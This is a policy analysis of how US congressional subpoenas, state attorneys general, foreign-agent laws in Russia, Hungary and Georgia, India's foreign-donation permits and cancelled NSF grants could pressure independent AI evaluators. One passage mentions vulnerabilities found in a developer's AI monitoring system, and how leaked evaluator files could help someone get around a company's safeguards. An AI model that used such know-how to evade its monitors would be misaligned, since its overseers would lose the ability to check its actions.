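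The House Ways and Means Committee (2026) wants to know whether tax law should do more to reveal foreign influence on charities. In its cover letters, it cites a report that more than $22 million from Singham's donor-advised fund reached The People's Forum between 2017 and 2022, and over $16 million went to Tricontinental. The committee argues that shell companies and the fund hid where the money came from. Goldman Sachs closed the fund in early 2024, but no law required it to tell anyone. The committee has identified a gap in disclosure, and studying an actual case is a reasonable way to decide whether to close it.

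The groups objected that they couldn't tell which documents were relevant because the committee had changed its stated purpose between letters. This argument comes from *Watkins v. United States* (1957), in which the Supreme Court threw out a contempt conviction because the witness couldn't tell how the questions related to the inquiry. The groups also compared the inquiry with those of the House Un-American Activities Committee (HUAC), which questioned people about communism. The committee relied on *Barenblatt v. United States* (1959), in which the Court voted five to four to uphold the conviction of a teacher who had refused to answer HUAC's questions.

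The groups were blunter in public. Manolo De Los Santos, who runs The People's Forum, called the subpoena a "wholesale political attack on free speech", as Sundaram (2026) reported in *The People's Forum, NYC-based activist group, hit with House subpoena*. BreakThrough News told Common Dreams that it takes no money from foreign governments or institutions. A press-freedom group objected that a tax inquiry was a pretext to search a newsroom's files.

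The earlier letters from Smith's committee make it hard to fully accept its reply that it is interested in the groups' finances and not their opinions. According to ICNL's *FARA Congressional Investigations Impacting Nonprofits*, the committee accused The People's Forum of spreading foreign propaganda, citing its protests and events as evidence, and objected that BreakThrough News published content in line with Chinese Communist Party rhetoric. The committee had invoked FARA in those letters, but by July it was describing the Act as "contextual background", because only the Justice Department enforces it. A tax committee can therefore start by accusing a group of acting as a foreign agent and never have to prove it.

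The House Ways and Means Committee's *Chairman Smith Issues Subpoenas to CCP-Linked Singham Network Nonprofits* (2026) lists demands for communications with foreign officials and organisations about each group's finances, governance or structure. It also lists records of foreign donors who gave more than $5,000, even through a donor-advised fund. If the sample evaluator received the same demands, it would have to search its correspondence with the foreign institute, and it might not know who was behind some of its gifts. Smith could also get the evaluator's tax returns without its cooperation, because section 6103 lets the committee's chair request any return from the Treasury.

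### Donor names and state attorneys general

About 40 states require charities to register before they ask residents for donations. The attorney general of a charity's home state can investigate how it spends its money, sue its directors or ask a court to dissolve it. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued to dissolve the National Rifle Association in 2020, but a judge ruled out dissolution in 2022. FARA.us reports that Republican attorneys general have also accused particular groups of violating FARA. States can't enforce that law.

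California used to require registered charities to give the state the same list of major donors that they file with the IRS. Two conservative charities sued, and the Supreme Court struck the rule down 6–3 in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021). The Court required a demand for donors' names to be substantially related to an important government interest and narrowly tailored to it. It accepted that California had an important interest in preventing fraud by charities, but the state collected lists from tens of thousands of charities each year and hardly ever used them to begin an investigation. The state had also promised to keep the lists confidential, but left nearly 2,000 of them publicly accessible on its website.

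California lost *Bonta* despite having a legitimate interest in disclosure, so the Ways and Means Committee is wrong to dismiss the case in its letters as one about disclosure "untethered to any legitimate governmental interest". The committee could better argue that its subpoenas fit the ruling, because the Court suggested that a state could send a subpoena or an audit letter to a particular charity instead of collecting every charity's donor list. The committee has subpoenaed three groups whose funding it can describe in detail. Courts haven't settled how strictly *Bonta*'s tailoring requirement applies to Congress.

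The ruling would also do little to hide the sample evaluator's main donor, a private foundation. A charity like this one normally reports to the IRS the donors who give at least 2% of its contributions, or $720,000 out of $36 million. The foundation would be on that list, but private foundations already have to publish their grants, so *Bonta* mostly protects individual donors.

A targeted subpoena can reach much smaller donors. In 2023 New Jersey's attorney general, a Democrat, subpoenaed First Choice Women's Resource Centers, a Christian group that runs pregnancy centres and opposes abortion. He wanted donors' names, contact details and employers, among other records, to find out whether the group had misled donors about its work. First Choice sued in federal court. The lower courts considered the suit premature because the group would face no penalty unless a state court ordered it to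 comply.

In 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that First Choice could sue in federal court over New Jersey's demand for its donors' names. Such a demand can cause an injury before anyone enforces it, because donors may stop giving once they learn that an official wants their names. The Court didn't decide whether New Jersey was entitled to the records. An AI evaluator could use the ruling against a hostile attorney general of either party, but would still have to show that a demand had deterred its supporters or was likely to. The ruling leaves in place the protection that members of Congress have under *Eastland*.

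### What a developer's secrets would be exposed to

Donors aren't the only people who trust an evaluator with information. Depending on its access, it might have to surrender:

- test transcripts and raw chains of thought from unreleased models
- details of weaknesses in a company's safeguards, such as the vulnerabilities that METR and Redwood Research found in OpenAI's monitoring system
- the unredacted version of a published assessment
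- notes of interviews with the company's staff
- its own unpublished test questions, which become less useful if developers can train models on them

A confidentiality agreement doesn't excuse an evaluator from complying with a valid subpoena. Such agreements usually let the evaluator disclose what the law compels, after notifying the company so that it can object. The evaluator might be happy to show a regulator evidence that a model was dangerous, while the company might prefer to fight the demand for a year.

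The risk of a leak depends on who demands the records. In a lawsuit, a judge can limit who sees sensitive documents. The FTC must generally keep confidential what it gets through civil investigative demands, but it can't withhold the material from Congress and only has to notify the owner. If an evaluator were registered under FARA, Justice Department officials could inspect the records behind its disclosures at any reasonable time, without a subpoena.

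Congress is the riskiest recipient of an evaluator's records. A committee can agree to read trade secrets in private or accept redactions, but nobody can enforce that agreement in court. Members also can't be sued or prosecuted for what they disclose in their legislative work. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into a subcommittee's record. A member who wanted to embarrass an AI company could read an evaluator's files into the record too, including material that would help someone get around the company's safeguards.

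Evaluators who work inside a company have some protection if they leave its material on the company's machines, as METR's team at Anthropic may be able to do. The committee would then have to demand most of the documents from the company, which can afford a longer court fight. It could still call the evaluators to testify about what they saw. An evaluator that keeps its own copies can delete them on a regular schedule, but it must stop once it expects a demand, because destroying records to keep them from investigators is a crime.

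## Foreign-agent laws in Russia, Hungary and Georgia

Russia, Hungary and Georgia each introduced a foreign-agent law as a transparency measure. Such a law makes groups register, label themselves or accept limits because of foreign money or influence. Later, Russia extended its law to people who had never received foreign money, Georgia let its government veto foreign grants, and Hungary set up an office that investigated critics without having to accuse them of breaking any law. In June 2026, after a change of government, Hungary's parliament voted to abolish that office. Russia's targets included an election monitor and a pollster, which, like AI evaluators, measured something and published the results.

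### How Russia's law widened

Russia's parliament passed its foreign-agent law in July 2012, after a winter of protests over fraud in a parliamentary election. It applied to any nonprofit that received foreign money or property and engaged in "political activity". As the European Court of Human Rights explained in *Ecodefence and Others v. Russia* (2022), such a group had to register with the Ministry of Justice as a "foreign agent", label everything it published, pay for an annual audit and report on its foreign money every three months. A group that didn't register or label its work could face a fine of up to 500,000 roubles, then about €12,450. Anyone who maliciously avoided registration risked two years in prison.

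The Russian government said it wanted public control, security and greater transparency, and compared the law to the US Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA). But Russian officials, unlike American ones, didn't have to show that a foreign funder had requested or directed a group's activity, or even paid for it. In one case, they treated a refund from an Oslo hotel, which a group had overpaid for conference rooms, as foreign funding.

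The law exempted science, culture and environmental protection, but the exemptions helped little. The ministry listed Baikal Wave, an environmental group, partly for organising a conference on rivers, because expressing a view on official decisions counted as political. An AI evaluator that commented on a draft law would presumably have lost the science exemption in the same way. Senator Cruz's reading of FARA's academic exemption would have a similar effect.

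Parliament then widened the law step by step:

- In June 2014 it let the ministry add groups to the register without their consent.
- In November 2014 it barred listed groups from monitoring elections.
- In June 2016 it redefined political activity to include observing elections and publishing opinion polls.
- Between 2017 and 2019 it extended the law to media organisations, and later to individual journalists, according to IEU Monitoring (2024).
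- In 2018 it stopped listed groups from nominating prison monitors and from officially reviewing draft laws for corruption risks.
- In December 2020 it raised the maximum prison sentence to five years.
- In July 2022 it removed the need for foreign money.

Russia presented the 2017 change as retaliation for the US Justice Department requiring the American arm of RT, a Russian state broadcaster, to register under FARA.

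Russia's 2022 law lets officials list as a "foreign agent" anyone who receives foreign support or comes under foreign influence and engages in activities such as publishing on politics. Support includes organisational and scientific help, and influence includes persuasion. Read literally, the law could cover a researcher who publishes a new political opinion after a colleague in Berlin persuades her of it. People on the list can't teach children, work in government or receive state funding. Since March 2025, their royalties, rent and some other income earned in Russia have gone into special accounts that they can't use while listed. By the end of 2025, the Justice Ministry had listed more than 1,000 people and organisations.

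### An election monitor and a pollster

Golos began monitoring Russian elections in 2000. In April 2013 a court fined it for not registering as a foreign agent. The alleged foreign funding was a prize that Golos had returned to the Norwegian Helsinki Committee, a human-rights group. The Justice Ministry put Golos on the register on 5 June 2014, one day after gaining the power to register groups without their consent. That September the Moscow City Court overturned the fine because it found no evidence that Golos had received any foreign funds.

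The ministry kept Golos on the register anyway. In December 2015 a court upheld that decision on the new ground that one of Golos's project coordinators, a Russian citizen, had given it money he had received from abroad. Golos also paid three fines totalling 1.2 million roubles for not labelling its publications. In July 2016 a court ordered its dissolution for repeated violations.

Some members had already started a movement under the same name. It was unregistered, so there was no legal entity for a court to dissolve. The ministry listed the movement too, in 2021, but DW reported that it kept coordinating observers until the 2024 presidential election. The authorities stopped it with another law, which criminalises taking part in the work of foreign organisations that Russia calls "undesirable".

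In 2021 Russia had applied that label to ENEMO, a European network of election monitors. Police arrested Golos's co-chair, Grigory Melkonyants, in August 2023, and in May 2025 a Moscow court sentenced him to five years in prison for enabling ENEMO's activities. His lawyers argued that Golos had never belonged to ENEMO, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russian election monitor sentenced to 5 years in prison* (2025). Golos closed in July 2025. Meduza's *Losing Golos* (2025) cites an analyst's estimate that officials fabricated 22 million votes for Vladimir Putin in 2024, and reports that no nationwide group remains to document such fraud.

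The ministry listed the Levada Center, Russia's best-known independent pollster, as a foreign agent in September 2016. Polling had legally become a political activity three months earlier, and a pro-Kremlin movement had recently campaigned against the center. Officials counted payments from the polling company Gallup and several American universities as foreign funding. The political activities they cited included focus groups on housing and the director's remarks about corruption. For a research organisation with foreign clients, this precedent is more worrying than the Golos case, because universities commonly pay pollsters to run surveys. The sample evaluator's foreign contract is a similar arrangement.

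After Levada was listed as a foreign agent in 2016, its director, Lev Gudkov, said it would probably have to close (*Leading Independent Pollster Blacklisted as 'Foreign Agent'*, The Moscow Times, 2016). Zavisca and her co-author, American scholars whose surveys the Kremlin had blamed for the listing, expected the same. In *The Kremlin blamed our work when it declared Russia's most respected polling firm a foreign agent*, they warned that the label connotes "spy", which especially harms an organisation that needs strangers to answer its questions.

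Predictions that Levada would close were wrong, and it still publishes polls. But during the 2018 presidential campaign, it kept asking Russians how they would vote but stopped publishing the answers, for fear of fines or closure. As a result, Russians lost their main independent source of election polling during the campaign. Levada said openly that it was withholding results, so readers knew what was missing. An AI evaluator that dropped a warning without telling anyone would mislead its readers more. The government later told the European Court of Human Rights that Levada had won a state grant in 2018, apparently for research into palliative care.

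Levada may have survived because its polls usually showed high approval for Putin, whereas Golos collected evidence of officials' crimes. An evaluator might likewise last longer if its results sometimes pleased the government, which would give it a reason to keep producing such results.

### The ruling in *Ecodefence*

In June 2022, seven judges of the European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously for 73 Russian organisations that had challenged the country's foreign-agent law. The Court accepted that a state may want to know who funds nonprofits, and that foreign involvement in elections can justify stricter rules, but it had several objections to Russia's approach.

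Russia's foreign-agent law was too vague for any group to predict which money or activities would put it on the register. The term "foreign agent" also implied that a foreign funder controlled the group. Russia presumed this control without proving it, and a group couldn't rebut the presumption because evidence that it made its own decisions was legally irrelevant.

The judges also asked what problem the law was meant to solve. Since 2006 all Russian nonprofits had filed public annual reports that named their foreign sources of funding, and the government could not point to any defect in that system. The new law mostly made listed groups report the same information up to four times a year. An expert institute that intervened in the case put the extra cost at an average of 273,000 roubles a year per group.

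Listed groups faced fines of 100,000 to 300,000 roubles for late or missing paperwork, compared with 3,000 to 5,000 for other nonprofits. Groups could escape these burdens by giving up foreign money, but the Court called that a "false alternative" because the main domestic source was state grants, which went largely to organisations close to the government. It held that watchdogs should be free to raise money from a variety of sources, since this can make them more independent.

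By July 2015 the Council of Europe's human-rights commissioner had counted at least 189 court cases involving Russia's foreign-agent law, with at least 121 decisions against nonprofits and 28 in their favour. At least 20 groups had stopped some or all of their work. Some closed before the justice ministry had listed them as foreign agents, because they expected fines they couldn't pay.

The ruling did little to help the groups that won. Russia had already left the Council of Europe, the Court's parent body, after invading Ukraine. In December 2021 the Court had told Russia to suspend the dissolution of International Memorial, which documented Soviet repression, but Russia dissolved it in April 2022. The Court also ruled against the expanded law in *Kobaliya and Others v. Russia* (2024), which combined 107 applications.

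### Hungary

Hungary's 2017 law was clearer than Russia's about who had to register. An association or foundation had to register if it received more than 7.2 million forints (about €22,100) a year from abroad, whatever it did with the money. It then had to present itself as an "organisation in receipt of support from abroad", and it risked fines or dissolution if it refused. The government said the public should know who funded groups that influenced public life. Several of the best-known groups refused to register, and no court dissolved them.

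In June 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Hungary's law violated EU law. It accepted transparency as a legitimate aim, as the European Court of Human Rights did two years later. But it objected that the law treated all foreign support as a possible threat to the state, when €22,100 a year was too little to pose a serious one. It also found that the label would spread mistrust and deter foreign donors. Hungary repealed the law in April 2021, almost four years after passing it. EUobserver's *The EU Commission has blinked first in the face of Orbán's sovereignty law*, an opinion piece, argues that the repealed law's chilling effect outlasted the ruling.

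In December 2023 Prime Minister Viktor Orbán's government took another approach by creating the Sovereignty Protection Office. After the opposition's candidate for prime minister disclosed that his 2022 campaign had received money from abroad, the government said it needed a body to watch for foreign interference. The Office kept no register and couldn't fine anyone, but it could demand any information, including personal data, pass it to other authorities and publish its findings. No court could review its investigations, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-829/24* (2026).

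Hungary's Sovereignty Protection Office investigated the local branch of Transparency International and Átlátszó, an investigative news outlet. Telex's *Hungarian Parliament votes to abolish Sovereignty Protection Office* (2026) puts the Office's 2025 budget at 6.2 billion forints, or about €17.5 million. Átlátszó sued the Office over damage to its reputation and won in the court of first instance. The Office had argued that its reports were opinions, so a court couldn't examine whether they were true.

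Telex, another of the Office's targets, wrote in an opinion piece, *A farewell to Hungary's most harmful state institution* (2026), that companies hesitate to advertise with an outlet that officials have called a foreign agent, and that people become reluctant to give it information. Telex is hardly neutral, but its account is plausible. It also reports that the minister who ran Orbán's office repeatedly admitted to not reading the Office's reports, so the government evidently had little use for them as intelligence. If such an office published a report calling an AI evaluator a foreign instrument, developers might likewise decide that giving it access wasn't worth the trouble.

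In February 2026 Juliane Kokott, an advocate general who advises the Court of Justice, concluded that the Office's powers were partly disproportionate to the legitimate aim of protecting democratic debate. She thought the threat of an accusatory report could lead journalists to censor themselves. It also wasn't clear that the Office had to respect confidentiality between lawyers and clients.

Orbán's party had meanwhile tried to add penalties. A bill from May 2025 would have let the government list groups that the Office considered a threat to sovereignty and make them seek permission for foreign funding. The party took the bill off parliament's agenda in June without an official explanation, but Orbán promised to return to it.

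Viktor Orbán lost the election of 12 April 2026 to Péter Magyar's Tisza party, which had promised to abolish Hungary's Sovereignty Protection Office. On 30 June, parliament voted 135 to 44 to do so. The bill ends all the Office's proceedings and transfers its legal obligations, but not its work, to the justice ministry. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary's Sovereignty Protection Office Abolished* (2026) welcomed the vote, but the president had not yet signed the bill when it was published.

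Hungarian voters elected Tisza, which abolished the Office sooner than the Court of Justice could have. Abolition required a constitutional amendment, which Tisza could pass only because it had won more than two-thirds of the seats. A new government with an ordinary majority would probably have had to wait for the Court. Tisza's supermajority also let it end the president's term early and retire four constitutional judges, according to *Hungary* (Wahl, 2026), so the country's institutions still depend heavily on whoever holds two-thirds of parliament.

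### Georgia

Georgia's ruling party, Georgian Dream, withdrew its first foreign-influence bill in March 2023 after large protests, then passed a similar one over the president's veto in May 2024. The law required nonprofits and media that received more than 20% of their annual income from abroad to register as organisations "pursuing the interests of a foreign power" and publish their finances. The justice ministry could inspect them, and a group that refused to register faced a fine of 25,000 lari, about $9,000. The party said Georgians had a right to know who was funding political activity. Fewer than 500 organisations applied to register by the first deadline, and most prominent groups refused.

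The sample evaluator's foreign income, at 10% of its total income, would be well below Georgia's threshold. But if the private foundation that gives it $24 million a year withdrew, the $4 million foreign contract would make up 25% of the remaining $16 million. Officials could therefore turn an evaluator into a foreign-influenced organisation by scaring off a domestic donor, even if its foreign income stayed the same.

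In April 2025 Georgia's ruling party, Georgian Dream, passed a second foreign-agent law, with penalties of up to five years in prison. The party presented it as a direct translation of the US Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) and argued that Western governments could hardly object to a law the United States had kept since 1938. But American courts and officials have spent decades narrowing how FARA's broad wording is applied. Georgia copied the wording without those limits, so its officials are free to read it literally.

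Two weeks later parliament required foreign donors to get the government's approval before giving a grant to a Georgian organisation. A group that accepts an unapproved grant is fined twice the grant's value. Requiring approval gives officials more control than requiring registration, since they can stop the money before it arrives, as India can under its permit system. In early 2026 the ruling party moved to widen the definition of a grant and to add prison sentences of up to six years.

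Georgian prosecutors have also pursued critics without using any of these laws, so a group that complied with every foreign-funding rule could still lose access to its money. In August 2025 they had the bank accounts of seven organisations frozen in a sabotage investigation, alleging that the groups had helped equip violent protesters. One of the seven was the International Society for Fair Elections and Democracy, the country's leading election monitor.

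### What predicts these laws, and which features do the harm

*Hands Off My Regime!* (2016), by the political scientists Kendra Dupuy, James Ron and Aseem Prakash, found that 39 of 153 low- and middle-income countries had restricted foreign funding for nonprofits, mostly over the two decades to 2012. Countries that received a lot of foreign aid were more likely to do so, especially after competitive elections. This fits the timing of Russia's 2012 law better than that of Georgia's first law, which passed five months before an election. The finding is also a poor guide to rich countries such as the United States, where foreign aid plays no part in domestic politics.

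The political scientist Suparna Chaudhry (2022) found that governments tend to use violence against groups that pose an immediate threat, for example by organising protests, and to use legal restrictions against groups whose influence builds slowly. AI evaluators are in the second category.

The best-known study of the effects on nonprofits concerns Ethiopia, which in 2009 barred groups that got more than a tenth of their money from abroad from working on human rights. Dupuy, Ron and Prakash found that most local human-rights groups disappeared, and that the survivors rebranded or changed their work. Many sham organisations that existed mainly to collect grants also disappeared, so the law had some benefit. Counts of closures don't include groups that survived by dropping a sensitive subject. An evaluator could do the same by continuing to test models for software bugs but no longer testing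 whether they deceive people.

The laws in the three countries differ in ways that help to separate the harmful features from the tolerable ones.

| Law | Trigger | Public label | Heaviest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, 2012 | Any foreign money, plus "political activity" | "Foreign agent" | Two years in prison, later five |
| Russia, 2022 | Foreign support or influence, plus a listed activity | "Foreign agent" | Five years in prison |
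| Hungary, 2017 | More than about €22,100 a year from abroad | "In receipt of support from abroad" | Dissolution |
| Hungary, 2023 | Suspected work for foreign interests | None, but accusatory reports | None that the Office could impose |
| Georgia, 2024 | More than 20% of income from abroad | "Pursuing the interests of a foreign power" | Fines |
| Georgia, 2025 (registration) | Acting for a foreign principal | Agent of a foreign principal | Five years in prison |
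| Georgia, 2025 (grants) | Any foreign grant without approval | None | Fine of twice the grant |

Criminal penalties, though the most frightening feature, seem to have closed few groups directly in the early years of Russia's law. The government told the European Court of Human Rights that it had not yet applied them, and by then fines and lost funding had driven many organisations to dissolve. Prison became more important later, when the authorities wanted to stop people such as Melkonyants who had carried on without a registered organisation.

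The "foreign agent" label did harm that a fine could not, because it made people unwilling to deal with the groups that carried it. The Council of Europe's experts cited homeless people who refused shelter from a charity because it was a "foreign agent". Border guards on the Russian island of Sakhalin stopped working with an environmental group that had helped them catch poachers. AI evaluators depend on cooperation at least as much as these groups did.

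A vague trigger also makes every other feature of a law worse, because groups that can't tell what is forbidden have to avoid far more than the law covers. Numerical thresholds are clearer, although Hungary's was so low that it covered nearly every group with a substantial foreign grant. A disclosure law can be much narrower. Israel's 2011 act covered groups that received more than half their funding from foreign states, and mainly required them to report the donor, the amount, the purpose and any conditions.

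Official discretion is probably the most dangerous feature of these laws. Hungary's Office had almost no penalties of its own, but it could still harm its targets because officials chose whom to investigate and no court could stop them. In Russia, the ministry kept Golos on the register even after a court had found no foreign money. Like the harmful laws, FARA has broad wording, a damaging name and criminal penalties. But the Justice Department must persuade a court before it can put an unwilling group on the register. For an American evaluator, that is the main practical difference from the Russian system.

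## Foreign-donation permits and cancelled government grants

India requires nonprofits to hold a permit to accept foreign donations, and in January 2024 it cancelled the permit of one of its best-known research institutes. The United States has no such permit, but in spring 2025 its National Science Foundation (NSF) cancelled more than 1,000 research grants, including some for studying misinformation. An evaluator can protect itself against cancelled grants by refusing public money, but this doesn't help under a permit system, because officials can block private gifts from abroad.

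### How India's permit works

India passed its first Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act (FCRA) in 1976, during Indira Gandhi's emergency rule, and replaced it with a stricter one in 2010. A group must register with the home ministry, normally after three years of work, and renew the registration every five years. A newer group can ask for permission to accept a particular sum from a particular donor, much as every group in Georgia now must. Political parties and organisations that broadcast news or current affairs can't take foreign donations. Fees for services generally don't count as donations, so a genuine testing contract like the sample evaluator's would probably fall outside the law.

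The ministry can refuse or cancel a registration if it thinks the money is likely to harm the public interest or the country's economic interests. It can suspend the registration for 180 days while it investigates, and since 2020 it has been able to extend the suspension by another 180 days. A suspended group can't accept foreign money. It can spend up to a quarter of the foreign money it already holds, but only with the ministry's approval. A group whose registration is cancelled must wait three years to apply again.

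Parliament tightened the law in September 2020:

- Every group must receive its foreign money in an account at a single branch of the State Bank of India in New Delhi, which makes the money easy to watch and to freeze.
- A group can spend at most 20% of its foreign money on administration, down from 50%. The rules leave out the pay of research staff who collect or analyse field data, so an evaluator's testers might not count, but its lawyers and its rent would.
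- A group can't pass foreign money on to another organisation, even a registered one. A large institute can therefore no longer accept a grant and share it with smaller partners.

The government argued that foreign donations had almost doubled between 2010 and 2019 and that many recipients had misused the money or failed to file returns. It had already cancelled more than 19,000 registrations between 2011 and 2019, and by 2024 the total was above 20,000, with roughly 16,000 still active. Most of these cancellations probably had nothing to do with dissent, since the usual ground was missing paperwork, but a ministry that cancels thousands of permits on that ground can easily include a few critics. Both main parties have used the law this way. In 2012 a Congress-led government moved against groups it linked to protests at a nuclear power station.

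India's Supreme Court upheld the main 2020 changes in April 2022, ruling that nobody has an absolute right to receive foreign donations.

### The Centre for Policy Research

The Centre for Policy Research (CPR), founded in New Delhi in 1973, studies subjects such as city government, air pollution and welfare budgets, often for Indian ministries and states. Before the government acted, it had nearly 240 employees, and about three-quarters of its receipts depended on its FCRA permit, according to *Layoffs, pay cuts* (Rajpurohit, 2023). Its running costs also depended on the permit, since overhead charges on foreign grants supplied 31 million of the 47 million rupees in its core budget, according to the accounts in its *Annual Report 2021–22*. The permit had been due for renewal in October 2021, and the ministry had not yet decided on CPR's application.

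Tax officials inspected CPR's office on 7 September 2022. In December they accused it, in a 33-page notice that Rajpurohit obtained, of diverting funds to activism and lawsuits. The notice focused on an environmental programme funded by Namati, a legal-empowerment organisation that had given CPR 115.5 million rupees over five years. Through it, CPR had worked with a local group in Hasdeo, a coal region where the Adani conglomerate has nine mining blocks. The group's leader had also led the protests against mining there. The tax department said the programme's real purpose was to file complaints and lawsuits. A member of CPR's board replied that CPR was not named in any public-interest lawsuit except where someone had sued it.

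The department could reasonably ask how a programme that trained local workers as paralegals fit a charity registered for research and education. But Namati's funding came to only about 23 million rupees a year, and the government's response also stopped work on sanitation, housing and air pollution.

The home ministry suspended the permit on 27 February 2023, and on 30 June the tax department retroactively cancelled CPR's charitable registration. CPR had been tax-exempt for almost five decades, according to The Northlines' *First FCRA, now think tank CPR loses its tax exempt status*. By July about 180 employees had left, and senior researchers had given up between half and all of their pay. One of them told Rajpurohit that Indian donors were "developing cold feet" too.

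Courts gave CPR quick but partial relief. In *Centre for Policy Research v. PCIT (Central)* (2024), the Delhi High Court put the tax cancellation on hold because it would stop CPR from accepting Indian contributions and do irreparable harm. The Supreme Court dismissed the tax department's appeal in *PCIT v. Centre for Policy Research*. In October 2023 the High Court also let CPR use a quarter of its unspent foreign money, according to NewsClick's *Delhi HC Allows CPR to Access to 25% Unutilised Funds*. Verdictum reported that the judge counted fixed deposits as well as the current account, which made the quarter much larger. The suspension had frozen more than 220 million rupees (about $2.7 million), so CPR could presumably use about 55 million.

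On 10 January 2024 the ministry cancelled the permit. It alleged that CPR had used foreign funds to harm India's economic interests and to support protests and legal battles against development projects, according to The Federal's *Govt cancels FCRA registration of Centre for Policy Research*. It also cited CPR's reports, which it called "current affairs programmes", according to Newslaundry's *Year after suspension of licence, Modi govt cancels CPR's FCRA registration* (2024). Centre for Policy Research's *Statement* (2024) objected that the ministry was equating policy reports on a website with current affairs programming. The ministry's use of published reports as a ground for cancellation is the most worrying for an evaluator, because a group can stop working with protesters but can't do useful research on current policy without publishing it.

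| | Before the action | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, in rupees | 47 million in the core budget alone (2021–22) | 109.8 million in total | 9.9 million in total |
| Staff | Nearly 240 | About 60 (July 2023) | 32 names, some of them unpaid |
| Articles in the press and journals | More than 565 (2021–22) | About 280 | About 65 |

Income fell from about $1.3 million to less than $120,000 between the last two years, after the courts had temporarily restored the tax registration. The order allowed donors to give but didn't make them willing to. CPR's president stepped down in March 2024. Some of the research survived because the people doing it left to set up separate organisations. Centre for Policy Research's *Annual Report 2023–24* (2024) reports that members of its climate team did so, and its largest group, which studied government accountability, did the same a year later.

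CPR also became more dependent on the government that had cut off its foreign donations. The ministry responsible for water paid it 15.5 million rupees in 2023–24, or 14% of its receipts. According to Centre for Policy Research's *Annual Report 2024–25* (2025), the ministry paid it 6.2 million the next year, or 63% of a much smaller total. Officials who dislike CPR's work could now take away most of its remaining income by declining to renew a research contract.

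In March 2024, CPR appealed against the cancellation of its permit, which the government strongly opposed, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Delhi HC seeks Centre's stand on plea by think-tank*. CPR's latest annual report says that its dispute with the tax department continues. As of early December 2026, neither a court nor the tax tribunal appears to have issued a final ruling on the permit or the exemption.

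### How much Indian courts have helped

Other groups have won, but slowly. The ministry suspended the Socio-Legal Information Centre's permit in February 2022 and cancelled it that October. On 26 November 2026, more than four years later, a judge set the cancellation aside on appeal (Bhambhani, 2026, *Socio-Legal Information Centre vs Union Of India*). The judge also criticised the ministry for relying on "security inputs" that it would not show even to the court (Jha, *Delhi HC slams MHA for not disclosing "secret" inputs*). Another human-rights group's case came up seven times between May 2024 and January 2025. Its lawyer then had to submit the final arguments again because the judge had retired, according to ISHR, which tracks reprisals against people who work with the United Nations.

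Judges have also begun to narrow the ministry's grounds. Anand's *SC pulls up Centre for denying FCRA renewal* (2025) reports that the Supreme Court rebuked the government in September 2025 for refusing renewals on "technical grounds". In August 2026 the Kerala High Court ruled for two groups accused of paying for protests against a seaport. The Pioneer's *Kerala HC sets aside denial of FCRA renewal of two NGOs* (2026) quotes the court saying that an "undesirable purpose" doesn't mean one undesirable to the government. That reasoning would help CPR if the Delhi court adopted it. The New Indian Express' *FCRA cancellation only bars foreign funds* (2026) reports that in September the Delhi High Court left in place an order that lets the Commonwealth Human Rights Initiative spend part of its reserve.

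In March 2026 the Indian government introduced a bill to tighten control over the funds and assets of groups whose registration has lapsed, according to a headline in Bar and Bench. Outlook India's *Shashi Tharoor Slams FCRA Amendment Bill 2026* (2026) reports an opposition MP's complaint that the bill expands official control over nonprofits and their property. Parliament sent the bill to a joint committee in August.

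### The cancelled science grants

On 18 April 2025 the NSF, the main US funder of basic research outside medicine, published a statement of priorities and began cancelling awards that didn't fit them. The agency said it would no longer support research meant to combat misinformation or disinformation if others could use the work to infringe Americans' free speech. It relied on an order President Trump signed on his first day in office, in which he accused the previous administration of pressing online platforms to censor people. The NSF also cancelled many grants concerned with diversity. By early May it had ended more than 1,000 awards, some halfway through.

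The notices said that the awards no longer served the agency's priorities, and that the decision was final and recipients couldn't appeal. Recipients could claim some costs they had already incurred but lost the rest of the money.

An elected government can decide that it no longer wants to pay for a line of research. Many conservatives also sincerely believed that work on misinformation had given platforms an excuse to remove their posts, and several disinformation research centres had come under political pressure before 2025. Cancelling awards in progress is harder to defend, because they had passed peer review and universities had hired people for them. The category of research meant to combat misinformation is also broad enough to cover some AI evaluation. It could include a study of how easily a model can generate persuasive lies about an election, even if nobody involved proposes removing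 posts.

On 7 August 2025 Trump signed *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking*, an executive order that makes such cancellations easier. It changes the grant process at several points:

- Before an agency advertises a discretionary grant (one whose recipient it can choose), a senior political appointee reviews the announcement.
- Appointees also review the awards, which must "demonstrably advance the President's policy priorities" where that applies.
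- Peer reviewers can still give advice, but appointees must use their own judgement and not routinely defer to it.
- New grants must let the agency terminate for its own convenience, including when an award no longer serves its priorities or the national interest. Agencies should add the same term to existing grants where they can.

Grants used to be more secure for recipients than contracts, because federal rules tied termination to the award's own terms. Lawyers for researchers have argued that a new administration's priorities aren't a valid reason to end a grant made under earlier ones. That argument is much weaker for a grant that contains the new clause.

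### Which conditions the government can attach

Nobody has a right to a federal grant, but the government can't use one to control what a recipient says outside the funded program. This limit is part of the rule against unconstitutional conditions, which bars officials from making a benefit depend on giving up a constitutional right. The clearest modern example is *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013). Congress had offered money to groups fighting HIV and AIDS abroad, but they couldn't spend it on promoting prostitution, and nearly all of them had to adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Several groups objected to the policy requirement because it would alienate the sex workers they were trying to help.

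The Supreme Court struck down the required policy by six votes to two. Chief Justice Roberts separated conditions that define what a programme pays for from conditions that reach speech outside the programme. The limit on spending, which the groups hadn't challenged in that appeal, was an ordinary condition of the first type. The required policy was of the second type because it made recipients profess a belief as their own, even in work they paid for privately. Justice Scalia argued in dissent that the government may choose partners who share its aims. That argument is reasonable for a campaign against disease but much weaker when the government is funding a neutral test.

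Under this ruling, an agency could fund an AI evaluator to test models for cyberattack skills and forbid it to spend that money on a report about unemployment. The agency couldn't require the evaluator to declare that fears of AI takeover are baseless, or to stop publishing privately funded research on AI takeover.

The case returned to the Court in 2020 over the groups' foreign affiliates. By five votes to three, the Court ruled that legally separate foreign organisations have no First Amendment rights when they operate abroad, even if they share a name and a mission with an American group. A federal agency could therefore require an American evaluator's separately incorporated London affiliate to adopt the government's view as a condition of a grant, even though it could not require this of the evaluator itself.

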